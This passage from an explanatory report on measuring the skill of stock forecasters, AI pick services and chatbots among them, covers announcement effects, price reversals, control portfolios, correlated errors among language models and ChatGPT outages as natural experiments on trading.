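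Successive versions of the study gave different speeds for the reversal. The first draft covered 246 picks from the summer and autumn of 2005. It found an average overnight jump of 1.96%, and the 5.19% gain on the smallest companies had gone within 12 trading days (O'Shaughnessy, 2006, *`Mad Money' stock picks show success often fleeting*). A 2010 version had 826 picks and an average jump of 2.4% (Dakken, *Booyah! An Analysis of Mad Money Stock Recommendations*). The published version by Engelberg and colleagues describes a reversal over "the next few months". An evaluator who chose the end date after seeing the prices could report almost any value of *g*, so it is better to fix the date in advance and publish the whole path of returns.

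The cost of short selling helps explain why reversals can be slow. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. On the day after a Cramer pick, short sales rose from 2.5 to 4.2 shares per thousand outstanding, but borrowing also became more expensive, especially for the shares that had jumped most. Shares can therefore stay overpriced even when professional traders recognise the mistake, and a test that covers only a brief period may count the overpricing as information.

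The average gain shrank only for picks with no other news in the searches described earlier. For these 173 picks, it fell from 3.8% after one day to 1.1% after 50 days, so *g* was 71%. For the 160 picks with news, the average gain rose from 2.0% to 2.7%. This is consistent with Cramer's recommendation alone causing temporary buying and news causing a lasting change in price. However, companies with no news tend to be smaller, and after allowing for size the researchers found no significant effect of news on the overnight jump. They don't report the same adjustment for the reversal, so size may explain some of that difference too.

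Viewers who waited a day generally did badly. A portfolio that bought the no-news picks one day after the show and held each for 50 trading days lost 1.1 percentage points a month, after adjustment for market movements and the kinds of shares it held. The exact figure is unreliable because it rests on only eleven monthly returns. Cramer objected that the first draft ignored the show's repeated warnings against buying immediately. That is a fair defence of the advice but, judging by the jump, many viewers bought at once anyway.

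The published study found only weak price effects for Cramer's sell recommendations. One likely reason is that any viewer with money can buy a share, while only existing owners and the few viewers who sell short can act on advice to sell. If AI followers behave similarly, a service's sell picks may give cleaner evidence of its skill than its buy picks. Sell picks may still have some influence on prices. Kryzanowski and Rouhghalandari (2021), in *Does the Mad Money Show cause investors to go madly attentive?*, studied the show from 2006 to 2020 and found that shares fell after sell recommendations and had more than recovered by day 20.

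### Audience size as a dose

If a television broadcast has an effect, a larger audience should usually produce a larger effect. Engelberg and colleagues tested this using nightly audience estimates from the ratings company Nielsen. The 6 p.m. broadcast's audience averaged 213,000 viewers and ranged from 73,000 to 304,000.

The overnight jump was more than 0.8 percentage points larger when the number of watching households with incomes above $60,000 was one standard deviation (about 34,000 households) higher. The number of poorer households watching made no detectable difference, presumably because they had less money to invest. The jump was smaller on nights when Cramer made more picks, as it would be if viewers divided their money among them. Picks from the "lightning round", in which Cramer gives callers quick answers, produced jumps about 2.5 percentage points smaller than picks he had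 prepared and discussed at length, after allowing for company size and several other differences.

These results are good evidence that the audience's orders moved prices. Comparing reversals across audience sizes helps separate price pressure from real information spreading faster. Suppose that widely read picks jump by 5% and little-read picks of the same quality by 1%. If price pressure caused the difference, the widely read picks should fall back towards 1%. If information spread faster through the larger audience, the little-read picks should keep rising towards 5%. The gap closes in both cases, so an evaluator needs to check which group moved.

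An AI service could measure its dose better than a television channel can. Nielsen estimates how many households have a programme on, but a service can count how many followers received a pick and how many opened it within ten minutes. If customers link their brokerage accounts, it can also record how many placed an order and how much they spent. A chatbot's dose could be the hourly total of favourable answers, as suggested earlier. The Nielsen results suggest weighting followers by the money they have available, since a million readers without brokerage accounts may move a price less than a few thousand active traders.

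A rising price attracts attention, so if an evaluator counts queries over a whole day, the jump may have caused the queries. Kryzanowski and Rouhghalandari dealt with this by measuring activity between 6 and 8 p.m., during and just after the show, while the main exchanges were closed. They counted requests for company filings on EDGAR, the American securities regulator's public database, and posts on Stocktwits, a social network for investors. When a company's chief executive or another senior figure appeared as a guest, requests rose 47% and posts 335% above their usual levels.

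The researchers removed automated downloads to measure human attention. An evaluator of AI forecasts should keep automated requests but count them separately, because trading agents are part of a pick's audience.

Even an audience measured before the price moves may not be independent of the news. People may watch or log in when markets are turbulent, and a service gains followers after a run of good picks. *Journalists and the Stock Market* (Dougal, Engelberg and colleagues, 2011) avoids a similar problem. From 1970 to 2007, several journalists took turns writing the Wall Street Journal's daily market summary, often on a regular schedule. Knowing who wrote the summary helped to predict the Dow Jones index's return that day and the next. To rule out that editors had chosen writers to suit the market, the researchers repeated the test using only what past schedules implied about who would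 write. The result was weaker but still significant.

Someone evaluating an AI forecaster could do something similar by using the usual audience for the hour and weekday of release instead of the actual audience. If picks released at the busiest times jump more and then fall back more, influence is the more likely explanation. This works only if the service doesn't save its best picks for those times.

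Checking whether followers still own the shares also helps. Kryzanowski and Rouhghalandari used hourly records of how many customers of Robinhood, a popular trading app, held each company's shares. A guest interview increased the number of holders by 1.6% the next day, but the effect disappeared within ten days. Price pressure should weaken as such buyers leave. Researchers could also look for this pattern when ChatGPT outages stop some trading.

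### How the estimation window can create a reversal

*Market response to analyst recommendations in the “dartboard” column* (Albert and Smaby, 1996) challenged the finding that the price jump in the Dartboard picks had reversed. Earlier studies had estimated each share's expected return from the period before publication. When Albert and Smaby used a period after publication instead, the jump was about the same size, but the reversal was no longer significant.

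The estimation window can make this much difference because forecasters often choose shares that have recently risen. Of the 388 Cramer picks that Engelberg and colleagues could match to past returns, 160 were in the top fifth of shares by return over the previous year, about twice as many as expected from random selection. Dakken cites a separate study in which 2,260 Cramer picks rose by an average of 4.45% in the 20 days before the recommendation, or 3.24% after adjusting for company size.

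If the estimation window includes an unusual rise, the estimate of *a*, the constant in the market model, will be too high. Call the error δ. The evaluator then calculates

measured *AR* = *R* − (*a* + δ + *bR*ₘ) = true *AR* − δ.

The model projects the unusual rise forward, so it records a false loss of δ on every day the rise doesn't continue. The error is only 2δ over days 0 and 1, which explains why Albert and Smaby's jump hardly changed, but it grows to 59δ over days 2 to 60. If δ is 0.02 percentage points a day, the false reversal is about 1.2 points.

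An error of that size is easy to make. An extra 5% gain at any time in a 250-day estimation window raises the average daily return by 0.02 points. If the service in the invented example had picked shares that had already made such a gain, the true fall over days 2 to 60 would be 1.3 points instead of 2.5. With the same prices, the share of the jump given back would drop from 62.5% to about a third.

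Some of the reported Cramer reversals are more exposed to this problem than others. Kryzanowski and Rouhghalandari estimated expected returns over a 200-day window ending 30 days before each show. For guest interviews, they found an average CAR of +0.64% after one day and −0.95% by day 20. For the bias to explain that whole fall, the shares would need to have outperformed the model by about 17 percentage points during the window. That is a lot, but 42% of the companies came from the best-performing fifth of the market over the previous year, so the bias could explain much of the fall. The reversal found by Engelberg and colleagues is stronger evidence because they compared each pick with similar shares over the same days, which requires no estimate of *a*.

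Moving the window to the period after publication will make the estimate of *a* too low, and hide part of the reversal, if a slow reversal continues into the new window. A recent winner's expected return may also be somewhat above average, in which case part of δ is not an error. Dakken cites a well-known study by Jegadeesh and Titman in which shares that had risen over six months tended to outperform over the next six. Albert and Smaby could not reject the possibility of price pressure, and with so much noise over several weeks, a real reversal can easily fail to reach significance.

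One remedy is to end the estimation window before the recent rise began. Another is to set *a* to zero and subtract only the part of the return that the market explains. This also removes the chance error in estimating *a*, which would otherwise increase the standard error in the invented example from 2.3 to about 2.6 points. An evaluator can also compare the picks with other shares that had risen by the same amount. If these methods give very different values of *g*, the evaluator should publish the range.

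The gap between dealers' buying and selling prices can create a smaller false reversal. When followers are rushing to buy, the last trade on day 1 is likely to be at the dealers' selling price, which is the higher of the two, while the last trade on day 60 may be at either price. For a small company with a gap of 1%, this alone could make the share appear to lose about 0.5%. Using the midpoint between the two prices removes the effect.

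### Information that reverses

Even a correctly measured reversal doesn't prove that the forecaster lacked skill. Suppose a pick contains information that makes a share worth 2% more, but followers overreact and push its price up 5%. The overreaction later reverses and the price falls 3 points, so *g* is 60%, even though the forecaster was right about the company.

Finance researchers disagree about how often this happens. *Weekly Momentum* (Kelly and Gutierrez, 2015) describes two explanations for why share prices tend to reverse part of the previous week's movement. Some economists think investors overreact to news about companies. Others point out that reversals are strongest in heavily traded shares that are hard to buy or sell without moving the price, and attribute them to pressure from people who need to trade quickly. The paper's own results fit both explanations.

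Comparing days with and without news helps show how much reversal is normal. In *Does Public Financial News Resolve Asymmetric Information?* (2010), the economist Paul Tetlock (not Philip Tetlock, who named the superforecasters) made this comparison using 2.2 million news events from the Dow Jones archive between 1979 and 2007. He measured how much of a share's return on a given day reversed over days 2 to 10. He left out day 1 because trades that alternate between dealers' buying and selling prices can look like reversals. After days without news, an average of 10.2% of the original movement reversed, compared with 6.4% after news days. He calculated that reversals were 38% smaller when there was news.

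These figures suggest a better baseline than zero for judging reversals after an AI service's picks. By Tetlock's averages, a 4% jump would lose about 0.4 percentage points over days 2 to 10 if no news accompanied it, and about 0.3 if news did. If a service's picks lose 2 points over the same days, its followers are causing a reversal well beyond ordinary market behaviour. If they lose 0.3, the reversal is no reason to doubt the service. But most price movements on days without news also lasted through day 10, so a jump without a headline may still reflect information that some investors had and no journalist had reported.

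Trading volume is also hard to interpret by itself. Tetlock found that for small or thinly traded shares, high volume went with larger reversals on days without news but smaller ones on days with news. An evaluator can therefore learn little from the doubled volume in the Dartboard study without knowing what other news there was. Heavy trading in a small company after an AI pick, with no other news, would be a stronger sign of price pressure.

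The US Leading Economic Index is a clearer case because it combines statistics already published elsewhere into a monthly figure. *Management Insights*, a journal's research summary, describes work on the index by Gilbert, Kogan, Lochstoer and Ozyildirim. Anyone could calculate the figure beforehand, yet its release moved prices temporarily, apparently because some investors mistook it for news. Many AI forecasts also combine public facts into one number. A good combination can be new information if nobody else has worked it out, but if a forecast only repeats what is already known and many readers take it for a discovery, the resulting jump should fade.

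The measured reversal can be too small as well as too large. A skilled forecaster's information may reach other investors gradually, so that it keeps pushing the price up while the followers' price pressure fades. If the fading pressure lowers the price by 3 points over two months and the slow-spreading information raises it by 3, the evaluator will measure no reversal. The evaluator can't tell from the published picks alone that the two movements cancelled out.

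### Influence that lasts

Followers' buying can also raise a price for a long time without any information behind it, most simply when the recommendation stays in force. A television pick lasts a few minutes, but a chatbot may give the same favourable answer to new users every day for months, and new buyers can replace those who leave. The price may then start to fall only when the answer changes. An evaluator should therefore keep tracking the price after the service drops the pick. If the price fell then, with no bad news about the company, that would suggest that continued buying had been holding it up.

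A higher price can also make the company more valuable. Suppose a company has 100 million shares worth $10 each. An AI pick pushes the price up by 4%, to $10.40, and the company sells 20 million new shares at that price, raising $208 million. The company is now worth $1,208 million, or about $10.07 for each of its 120 million shares. When the followers lose interest, the price settles 0.67% above where it began. A sixth of the jump is now permanent, at the expense of whoever bought the new shares.

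If a company issues new shares equal to a fraction *n* of its existing ones at the inflated price, *n*/(1 + *n*) of the jump is permanent. This assumes that the money raised is worth only its face value. If it pays for a profitable factory that the company could not otherwise have built, the lasting gain will be larger. A high share price may also persuade a bank to lend at a lower rate, help the company hire staff with share options, or make customers who worried that it might go bankrupt more willing to sign long contracts. The pick would then be fully self-fulfilling, because the company's profits would rise as well as its share price.

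All of this would count as information under a reversal test, but it is part of the announcement effect under the definition of skill used here, because the company would have been worth less if the service had kept its pick private. A forecaster who foresaw the whole chain of events would deserve credit under the rival definition, but a service could also start that chain without foreseeing any of it.

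Effects like these should leave evidence in company records, so an evaluator can look for share sales and new loans in the months after publication and compare picks whose companies raised money with picks whose companies didn't. A lasting jump is much better evidence that the forecast contained information if the company is large and neither raised capital nor gained customers over the 60 days. If a small company sold shares a week after an AI service recommended it, a lasting jump could reflect either the forecast's information or the effects of the recommendation, and waiting longer won't show which.

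## Comparing picks with control portfolios

A pick can gain for months even if the forecaster has no skill and its followers don't buy the shares. Suppose an AI service prefers small, cheap technology companies, and such companies have a good quarter. Its picks will rise along with hundreds of shares it never mentioned. A *control portfolio* consists of shares that the forecaster did not pick but that match its picks in size, valuation, recent performance and industry. Subtracting the control portfolio's return from the picks' return removes what any similar share would have earned.

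These common returns can make up most of a record. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, had six language models trade 56 large American shares in replays of the markets of 2020, 2022 and most of 2026. In the median run, exposure to the market and to broad types of share accounted for 78% of the return. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant gain beyond that. Holding all 56 shares in equal amounts would have earned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500, because the list contains companies that stayed large. An evaluator should therefore draw the controls from the same list that the forecaster chose from.

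### Choosing comparable shares

The simplest control is a single *matched firm*, the unpicked company closest to the pick in market value, ratio of accounting value to market value, and share-price return over the past year, preferably in the same industry. The evaluator should measure these before publication, because a 4% jump on day 0 changes both a company's market value and its recent return.

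Evaluators often compare the two shares by their *buy-and-hold* returns, which compound from day to day:

(1 + *R*₁)(1 + *R*₂)…(1 + *R*ₜ) − (1 + *C*₁)(1 + *C*₂)…(1 + *C*ₜ),

where *R* is the pick's daily return and *C* is the control's. Compounding matters to anyone who owned the share. If a price rises by 50% and then falls by 50%, the returns add up to zero, but the owner has lost a quarter of the money.

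A single control brings its own luck into the comparison. Suppose that every share's return has standard deviation σ and that any two have correlation ρ. The difference between a pick and the average of *k* controls then has variance

σ²(1 − ρ)(1 + 1/*k*).

With one control, subtracting the control's return from the pick's reduces the variance only if their correlation ρ is above 0.5, and few pairs of shares are that closely correlated once the market's movements have been removed. With ten controls and a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 0.88σ², slightly less than the σ² of the pick alone.

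For this reason many researchers use *characteristic-matched portfolios*. They sort all listed shares into fifths by size, valuation and past return, which gives 125 groups. They then compare each pick's return with the average return of its group. The match is looser because companies in the same group can still differ a good deal.

*Random controls* show what a forecaster without skill would have earned. The evaluator replaces each pick with a share drawn at random from the same sector on the same day, repeats this many times, and ranks the real pick among the substitutes. Wang scored the agents' decisions this way and found an average rank at the 54th percentile, where 50 would mean no skill.

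None of these controls removes the announcement effect, because followers buy the picks but not most of the controls. If readers of a pick in one lithium miner also buy its rivals, the controls rise and the evaluator subtracts part of the effect. If readers sell a rival chipmaker to buy the one picked, the controls fall and the effect looks too large. Leaving out the closest competitors reduces both errors but makes the controls less similar to the picks. Sealed picks are better controls, since the same forecaster chose them by the same method.

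### Calendar-time portfolios

Matching doesn't correct for picks that overlap in time. If the invented service published ten picks a month and the evaluator followed each for 60 trading days, about thirty would be open on a typical day. A bad week for technology shares could lower the returns on all thirty.

A *calendar-time portfolio* extends the single-portfolio method for same-day picks, recording one return per day for all the open picks together. Each pick enters after publication and leaves 60 trading days later. The evaluator then fits the regression

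*R*ₚ − *R*_f = α + *b*(*R*ₘ − *R*_f) + *s*·SMB + *h*·HML + *m*·MOM + *e*.

Here *R*ₚ is the portfolio's return, *R*_f is the return on safe short-term government debt and *R*ₘ is the market's return. SMB is the return on small companies minus that on big ones. HML is the return on shares with a high accounting value relative to their price minus that on shares with a low one, and MOM is the return on recent winners minus that on recent losers. The coefficients *b*, *s*, *h* and *m* measure how strongly the portfolio moves with the market, SMB, HML and MOM, respectively. α, or *alpha*, is the average return that these exposures do not explain.

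The bad week now lowers a few daily returns of one portfolio instead of thirty separate results, and the regression tests alpha against the day-to-day variation in *e*.

This method gives a day with two open picks the same weight as a day with sixty, so alpha will understate the forecaster's skill if the forecaster publishes most when it finds the most bargains. The regression also assumes that exposures stay steady, but an AI service may switch from banks to chipmakers within a week. An evaluator can check for such shifts by splitting the record into shorter periods, though each will contain less data.

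### The invented picks after subtracting controls

Suppose the evaluator of the invented service finds ten matched controls for each pick. The controls' average abnormal return is 0.0% over days 0 and 1 and +0.4% over days 2 to 60.

| Average abnormal return, all figures invented | Days 0–1 | Days 2–60 | Days 0–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published picks | +4.0% | −2.5% | +1.5% |
| Sealed picks | not separated | not separated | +1.0% |
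| Controls | 0.0% | +0.4% | +0.4% |
| Published picks minus controls | +4.0% | −2.9% | +1.1% |
| Sealed picks minus controls | not separated | not separated | +0.6% |

Shares of this kind beat the market model's prediction by 0.4 percentage points regardless of who picked them, so the service deserves no credit for that difference. A follower who bought at the close of day 1 and held until day 60 lost 2.9% relative to similar shares. The published picks' +1.1% includes any remaining announcement effect, so it is not yet a measure of skill.

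None of the three net figures for the longer periods differs significantly from zero, given the standard errors of about 2.3 points found earlier. To reach a t-statistic of 2, the service would need about 250 independent picks for the followers' loss and about 1,800 for the 1.1% gain.

### Starting the clock when followers can buy

A public scorecard should measure returns from the first price a follower could have traded at. For a pick that appears after the market closes, this is the next opening price. During trading hours, it is the first price available once the alert has arrived. Many followers will be slower, so the scorecard should also show the return for those who trade an hour, a day or a week later.

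Barber, Lehavy and colleagues (2001), in *Can Investors Profit from the Prophets?*, measured how delay reduced the returns from following brokers' recommendations between 1986 and 1996. They sorted shares into five portfolios by average rating and moved a share at the close on the day its rating changed, so the results exclude the first day's jump. The top portfolio had an alpha of 4.13% a year in a regression like the one above. The alpha fell to about 2% for investors who reacted a week late and to less than 1% for those who reacted a month late. The strategy replaced its holdings more than four times a year, and after trading costs it did not reliably beat the market.

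Wang found a larger error when testing a simple rule that bought shares for a day after good company news and bet against them after bad news. When Wang matched headlines to prices by calendar date, the rule earned 0.32% a trade. With the actual publication times and the next opening price, it lost 0.067%. The difference came from 178 headlines that appeared after the close, which the first version traded at prices set before the news came out. An AI service makes the same mistake if it publishes a pick at 5 p.m. and measures the pick's success from that day's 4 p.m. close.

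Measuring returns from publication gives the forecaster no credit for information that the price absorbs before followers can trade. Followers' returns also include part of the announcement effect, since early buyers can profit from later buyers' orders. A profit that lasts after followers have stopped buying is good evidence of skill, but a loss like the invented −2.9% is only weak evidence against it, because a rush of buying can raise the price so much that followers lose money even on a well-informed pick.

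### Professionals against darts

The Dartboard contest provided random controls for professionals' stock picks. *The Performance of Stocks* (Liang, Ramchander and Sharma, 1995) compared 120 of these picks with 120 dart throws from October 1988 to June 1991.

| Days after publication | Professionals | Darts |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | +3.66% | −0.26% |
| 0–5 | +2.35% | +0.25% |
| 0–21 | +0.89% | +0.76% |
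| 0–42 | −1.51% | +1.51% |
| 0–84 | −6.31% | −0.96% |
| 0–125 | −9.22% | +0.12% |

The professionals' picks were significantly ahead of the darts after a week, level after a month and significantly behind after six months, though the six-month difference was barely significant (t = −1.97). Excluding the first two days, which someone who bought at the close of day 1 would have missed, the professionals' picks lost 12.9% relative to the market model, while the darts gained 0.4%.

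Fading price pressure can't explain a fall that size, because it can only reverse the original 3.66% gain. Either the professionals chose badly or the estimation window exaggerated the loss, a problem Albert and Smaby raised about other Dartboard studies. Liang and colleagues used a window of 250 trading days that ended about six months before publication. If the professionals' picks had beaten the market by 26 percentage points over that period, the exaggeration would account for the whole loss.

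Comparing the professionals' picks with shares chosen by dart doesn't correct this error, because the darts hit shares of every kind, while the professionals may have preferred recent winners. Random controls are good for judging luck, but the evaluator needs matched controls to account for a forecaster's preference for certain kinds of shares.

Liang and colleagues also note that professionals had an incentive to recommend shares they had a financial stake in, since publicity would raise the price. The owner of an AI service who buys shares before publishing its picks has the same incentive.

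### Robo-analysts

The best evidence on automated picks with little influence predates ChatGPT. *Human Versus Machine* (Coleman, Merkley and Pacelli, 2022) studied *robo-analysts*, computer programs that analyse companies and recommend shares with some human help. An earlier version covered more than 76,000 recommendations by seven firms between 2003 and 2018, according to The Irish Times' *Who needs human analysts when you've got robo-analysts?* A human analyst's upgrade typically raised a share's price by about 3%, while a robo-analyst's upgrade had at best barely a tenth of that effect.

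The later returns were in the opposite order. LeCompte's *Robo vs. Traditional Analyst Stock Recommendations* describes portfolios that bought one day after a recommendation and adjusted their holdings daily. The robo-analysts' buy recommendations had an alpha of 6.9% a year after adjustment for the market, company size and valuation, compared with 1.2% for the human analysts'. Adding adjustments for profitability and investment changed the figures to 6.4% and 1.7%. These extra adjustments are important because a program that reads company accounts could easily favour profitable companies without finding information that prices didn't already reflect.

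A small jump followed by high returns suggests skill. When hardly anyone trades on a recommendation, *Y*₁ is close to *Y*₀, so the later return is mostly what the share would have earned anyway. Price pressure usually produces a large jump followed by low returns.

The comparison with human analysts is less convincing. Suppose the 3% jump after a human upgrade reflected real information about the stock. A portfolio that buys a day later misses the jump, so the analyst gets no credit for information that investors acted on immediately. Readers of the robo-analysts had more left to earn after the announcement, but that doesn't show that the programs forecast better.

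The high returns may have other explanations. Neither set of adjustments includes momentum, so the returns may partly reflect a preference for shares that were already rising. Readers may also have bought slowly over several weeks, which would spread the announcement effect over the holding period instead of causing a jump. Data on readers' orders, or on whether the gains later reversed, would help test this. The returns also don't account for trading costs, which can be high for a portfolio that changes every day.

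The sell recommendations are the main reason for doubt. Sells made up 24% of robo-analysts' ratings, compared with 6% of human analysts'. But CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Man versus Machine*, a summary by the three researchers, reports that the shares robo-analysts rated as sells tended, if anything, to have positive abnormal returns. A program that understood accounts better than the market should have been able to identify both overpriced and underpriced companies. The buy results are still fairly good evidence of skill, but of a narrower kind than the headline figures suggest.

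### When AI models make the same mistakes

If three AI models recommend the same share, an investor may take their agreement as confirmation. An evaluator may use one model's picks as a benchmark for another's. Both practices work only if the models' errors are independent.

Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, collected daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large American shares from February to November 2026. When all three made a call on the same share and day, 97.0% of the results in calm markets were unanimous Buys. After a fall in the market, the figure was still 95.6%. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.96. Zhang converts this into an effective number of independent voters:

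3/(1 + 2ρ) = 3/(1 + 2 × 0.96) ≈ 1.03.

Three models together were therefore little more accurate than one. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% that Zhang calculates for equally accurate models with independent errors. The important finding is that the models seldom disagreed. The high correlation between their errors follows from this, because models that all recommend buying must be right or wrong together.

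In calm markets, the unanimous Buys were right 61.9% of the time, while 53.2% of all the share prices rose over comparable periods. After a fall, the figures were 69.0% and 61.9%. Zhang had not yet adjusted these figures for the shares' strong tendency to move with the market, so the lead of seven to nine points may not reflect skill.

Better models may make this problem worse. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues found that when two models on one leaderboard both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

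Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found the same tendency in trading decisions. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between a share's price and its true value. The remaining parts were more alike among more capable models. There were only 21 pairs to compare, all drawn from the same seven models, so the trend is less certain than its p-value suggests.

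Adding models removes only the errors they don't share, as with picks that move together. In the experiment by Ross and colleagues, a single model's errors had a variance of 0.021, and averaging any number of models could not bring the variance below 0.010.

Shared preferences also make controls harder to choose. A control for one AI service may be another service's pick. If the second service's followers push up the control's price, subtracting the control's return will make the first service's record look worse than it was. Matching on size and valuation also does not account for whatever makes a company's story attractive to language models. An evaluator could ask several popular models to rate the possible controls before publication, then compare each pick with shares the models liked equally well.

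### One policy, several scores

Zhang also tested a trading policy that bought when a rule combining the three models' calls gave a Buy signal, and sold when DeepSeek's call was Sell. How good the policy looked depended on how Zhang scored it.

When each call is scored separately, a Buy's score is the share's return over roughly the next 20 trading days, and a Sell's score is the negative of that return. The policy looked cautious by this method because it had a *beta* of 0.69, meaning its score moved by about 0.69% for each 1% movement in the Nasdaq-100 index. When Zhang scored the money actually invested, the beta was 1.63.

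The gap comes from the Sells. The policy only sold shares it already owned and never bet on a fall, so a sale reduced the amount it had invested without offsetting the risk of its other holdings. But the scores treat a Sell as a bet on a fall. If the market rises 10% and a volatile share rises 16%, a Buy of that share scores +16 and a Sell scores −16, so together they appear to have no exposure to the market.

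The two methods also led to different conclusions about skill. Alpha per call was 4.90% over 20 days, but its statistical significance depended on how Zhang calculated the interval. Alpha for the portfolio was 51% a year, with a 95% interval from 1% to 100%.

Neither figure shows whether the policy made money. Without DeepSeek's Sells, the combining rule also had an alpha of 51% a year, yet it lost $2.37 million while the full policy gained $4.99 million. The regression gives every day's percentage return the same weight, but a bad day loses more dollars when more money is invested. An evaluator should publish all three results. Per-call scores help assess individual judgements, but a subscriber who copies every trade will get the portfolio's result.

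Zhang built 2,000 control portfolios that kept the timing and amounts of the policy's trades but replaced its shares with random ones from the list. Only about 1% matched the policy's alpha, but Zhang had developed the rules on the same data. For the 22 purchases made after the rules were final, 28% of the random portfolios matched it, which is weak evidence of skill. Two chipmakers, Micron and AMD, also accounted for more than the whole profit, and without them alpha was −8% a year.

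### How a false signal can look valid

CFA Institute's *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis* (2026) warns that when many models trade on the same false signal, their orders can move prices and make the signal appear valid for a time. Suppose several popular models wrongly treat confident language from a company's executives as a sign of higher future profits. Their users buy shares in companies whose executives sound confident, and the prices rise. The controls are similar companies with more cautious executives, which don't get this boost, so the picks beat them. Models that learn from recent returns then give confident language more weight, which brings in more buyers. The picks start to lag only when new buying slows.

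Ross and colleagues simulated part of this process. Language models traded a single asset alongside traders who bought and sold at random. When the models received accurate information about the asset's value, adding more models kept the price closer to that value. The researchers then told every model, in commentary, that this value was 25–30% too high. When models did all the trading, the average gap between price and true value rose to between five and seven times the baseline. A forecast that the price would stay low could have looked accurate for as long as the models kept selling. But the commentary included instructions to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly tested whether the models would follow bad advice.

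Replaying a strategy on old prices can expose a false signal, because the agents' orders can't change those prices. In Wang's replays, the five models that traded regularly all favoured shares with positive news. But the news score had a correlation of only 0.004 with the ranking of returns over the next five days. Two of the models earned just as much when Wang removed the headlines. If thousands of similar agents had traded live, their buying might have made positive news look like a good signal.

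However, a replay needs a period that the model's training data doesn't cover. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was given no data, its guesses about share movements in 2022 had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual movements. For the period after its training cutoff, the correlation fell to 0.25. Hiding the companies' names, as Wang also did, reduces the problem.

*Ponzi Funds* (van der Beck, Bouchaud and Villamaina, 2024) studies exchange-traded funds, whose shares investors can buy and sell like those of a company. When money flows into such a fund, the fund buys more of the shares it already owns, which raises their prices and the fund's reported return. Investors responded to these self-inflated gains about as strongly as to other gains, which brought in more money. A good record may similarly bring an AI forecaster more influence.

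The researchers estimate the price pressure from a purchase as roughly

σ√(*Q*/*V*),

where σ is the share's daily volatility, *Q* is the amount bought and *V* is the normal daily trading volume. About half of this effect disappeared within five to ten days. With the invented picks' volatility of 3%, followers would have to buy about 1.8 times a normal day's volume to produce the whole 4% jump. If brokerage records showed that they had bought only a tenth of a day's volume, the formula would attribute about 0.95 points to them. The other three points would have to come from other buyers, who might have checked the service's reasoning or might be using models that had made the same mistake.

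## What happens to markets when ChatGPT goes down

An evaluator seldom has brokerage records showing how much a forecaster's followers bought. Surveys are a weak substitute. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) reports that more than 40% of retail investors use generative AI for investment decisions, but one survey behind that figure, by the broker eToro, counted people who "use or are open to using" it. Outages provide better evidence. When ChatGPT fails during the trading day, investors lose its advice for an hour or two but can still trade. If they had been acting on that advice, their trading should change.

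### Why an outage works as an experiment

Records of chatbot use can't show whether prices moved because of the advice or because of the news that people asked about. Ecker, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 1.7 million stock-related queries to one of China's largest AI platforms in the first half of 2024. Queries increased around company announcements, and the tone of the answers correlated with the same day's abnormal returns. But good news about a company could produce both a positive answer and a rising price. One of the researchers, Wu, told CUHK Business School that generative AI "aggregates and echoes existing market sentiment", though users who trust the answers might still push a price up.

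A server fault has nothing to do with any particular company's prospects, so comparing trading during an outage with trading at similar times when ChatGPT is running should show the effect of access to it. Eleven of the 21 outages in the study have known causes, including software bugs, database trouble and a power failure at a cloud provider. None was obviously connected to share prices. The other ten have no known cause, and a rush of questions on a hectic trading day might have overloaded the system. That would make trading look heavier during outages, so it can't explain a fall in trading.

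An outage can also interrupt more than ChatGPT's advice. Barbopoulos, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Market Efficiency When Machines Access Information*, studied programs that downloaded American company filings between 2003 and 2016. Programs running on cloud services helped prices adjust to the filings sooner. The researchers used cloud outages as a test but called them "bundled disruptions", because a cloud failure stops many activities at once. A data centre power failure that takes down ChatGPT could do the same.

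### How much trading stops

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that American trading volume fell significantly during ChatGPT outages. Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, describes eight major outages between February and August 2023, lasting from about 18 minutes to four hours. The researchers searched news reports to check that other services had not failed at the same times. Chong puts the fall at roughly 10% of average volume, and Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, at roughly 6%. Even 6% is large for a product that had launched only in November 2022.

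Trading volume didn't fall until about 30 minutes into an outage. This suggests that investors were using ChatGPT for research that led to later trades, rather than to place orders. An evaluator who measured only the first five minutes after a chatbot's answer would miss most of this kind of influence. The fall was larger for companies that had released news just before or during the outage, and for those with more shares held by institutions that trade often. Professional investors cut their trading more than individuals did.

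The study concentrates on individuals. It covers 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024 that overlapped with New York trading hours and lasted between 16 and 390 minutes. For each share, He compared every five-minute interval of an outage with the same five minutes on the previous five trading days. This removes fixed differences between companies and the usual patterns within the trading day. The final sample has about 1.56 million intervals for 2,340 shares.

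Exchange data don't name the buyer or seller. But brokers often fill individuals' orders away from the exchange at a fraction of a cent better than the best public price, so He counted off-exchange trades at fractional-cent prices as retail trades. During outages, retail volume fell by 5.6% and the number of retail trades by 6.3%, or about 440 shares and four trades in a typical interval. The true fall may be somewhat larger, because He dropped intervals with fewer than ten retail trades, which outages would make more common.

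But He's estimate may also be too high. In a placebo test that moved each outage a day earlier, volume still appeared to fall 43% as much as in the real outages, and the number of trades 58% as much. Neither placebo result was statistically significant, but with no effect to detect, both should have been close to zero. The four longest outages also account for half of the 2,120 outage minutes, so a few unusual days could strongly influence the results. One of the four, on 20 March 2023, is compared with the turbulent week after Silicon Valley Bank failed, so an ordinary day would have looked quiet even with ChatGPT running.

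The study by He is only partly a new test of the earlier finding, since 11 of the 21 outages fall within the months that Cheng, Lin and Zhao studied. Together, the two studies are still good evidence that some investors were trading on ChatGPT's output by 2023, but the size of the effect is less certain.

### Whether ChatGPT makes investors agree

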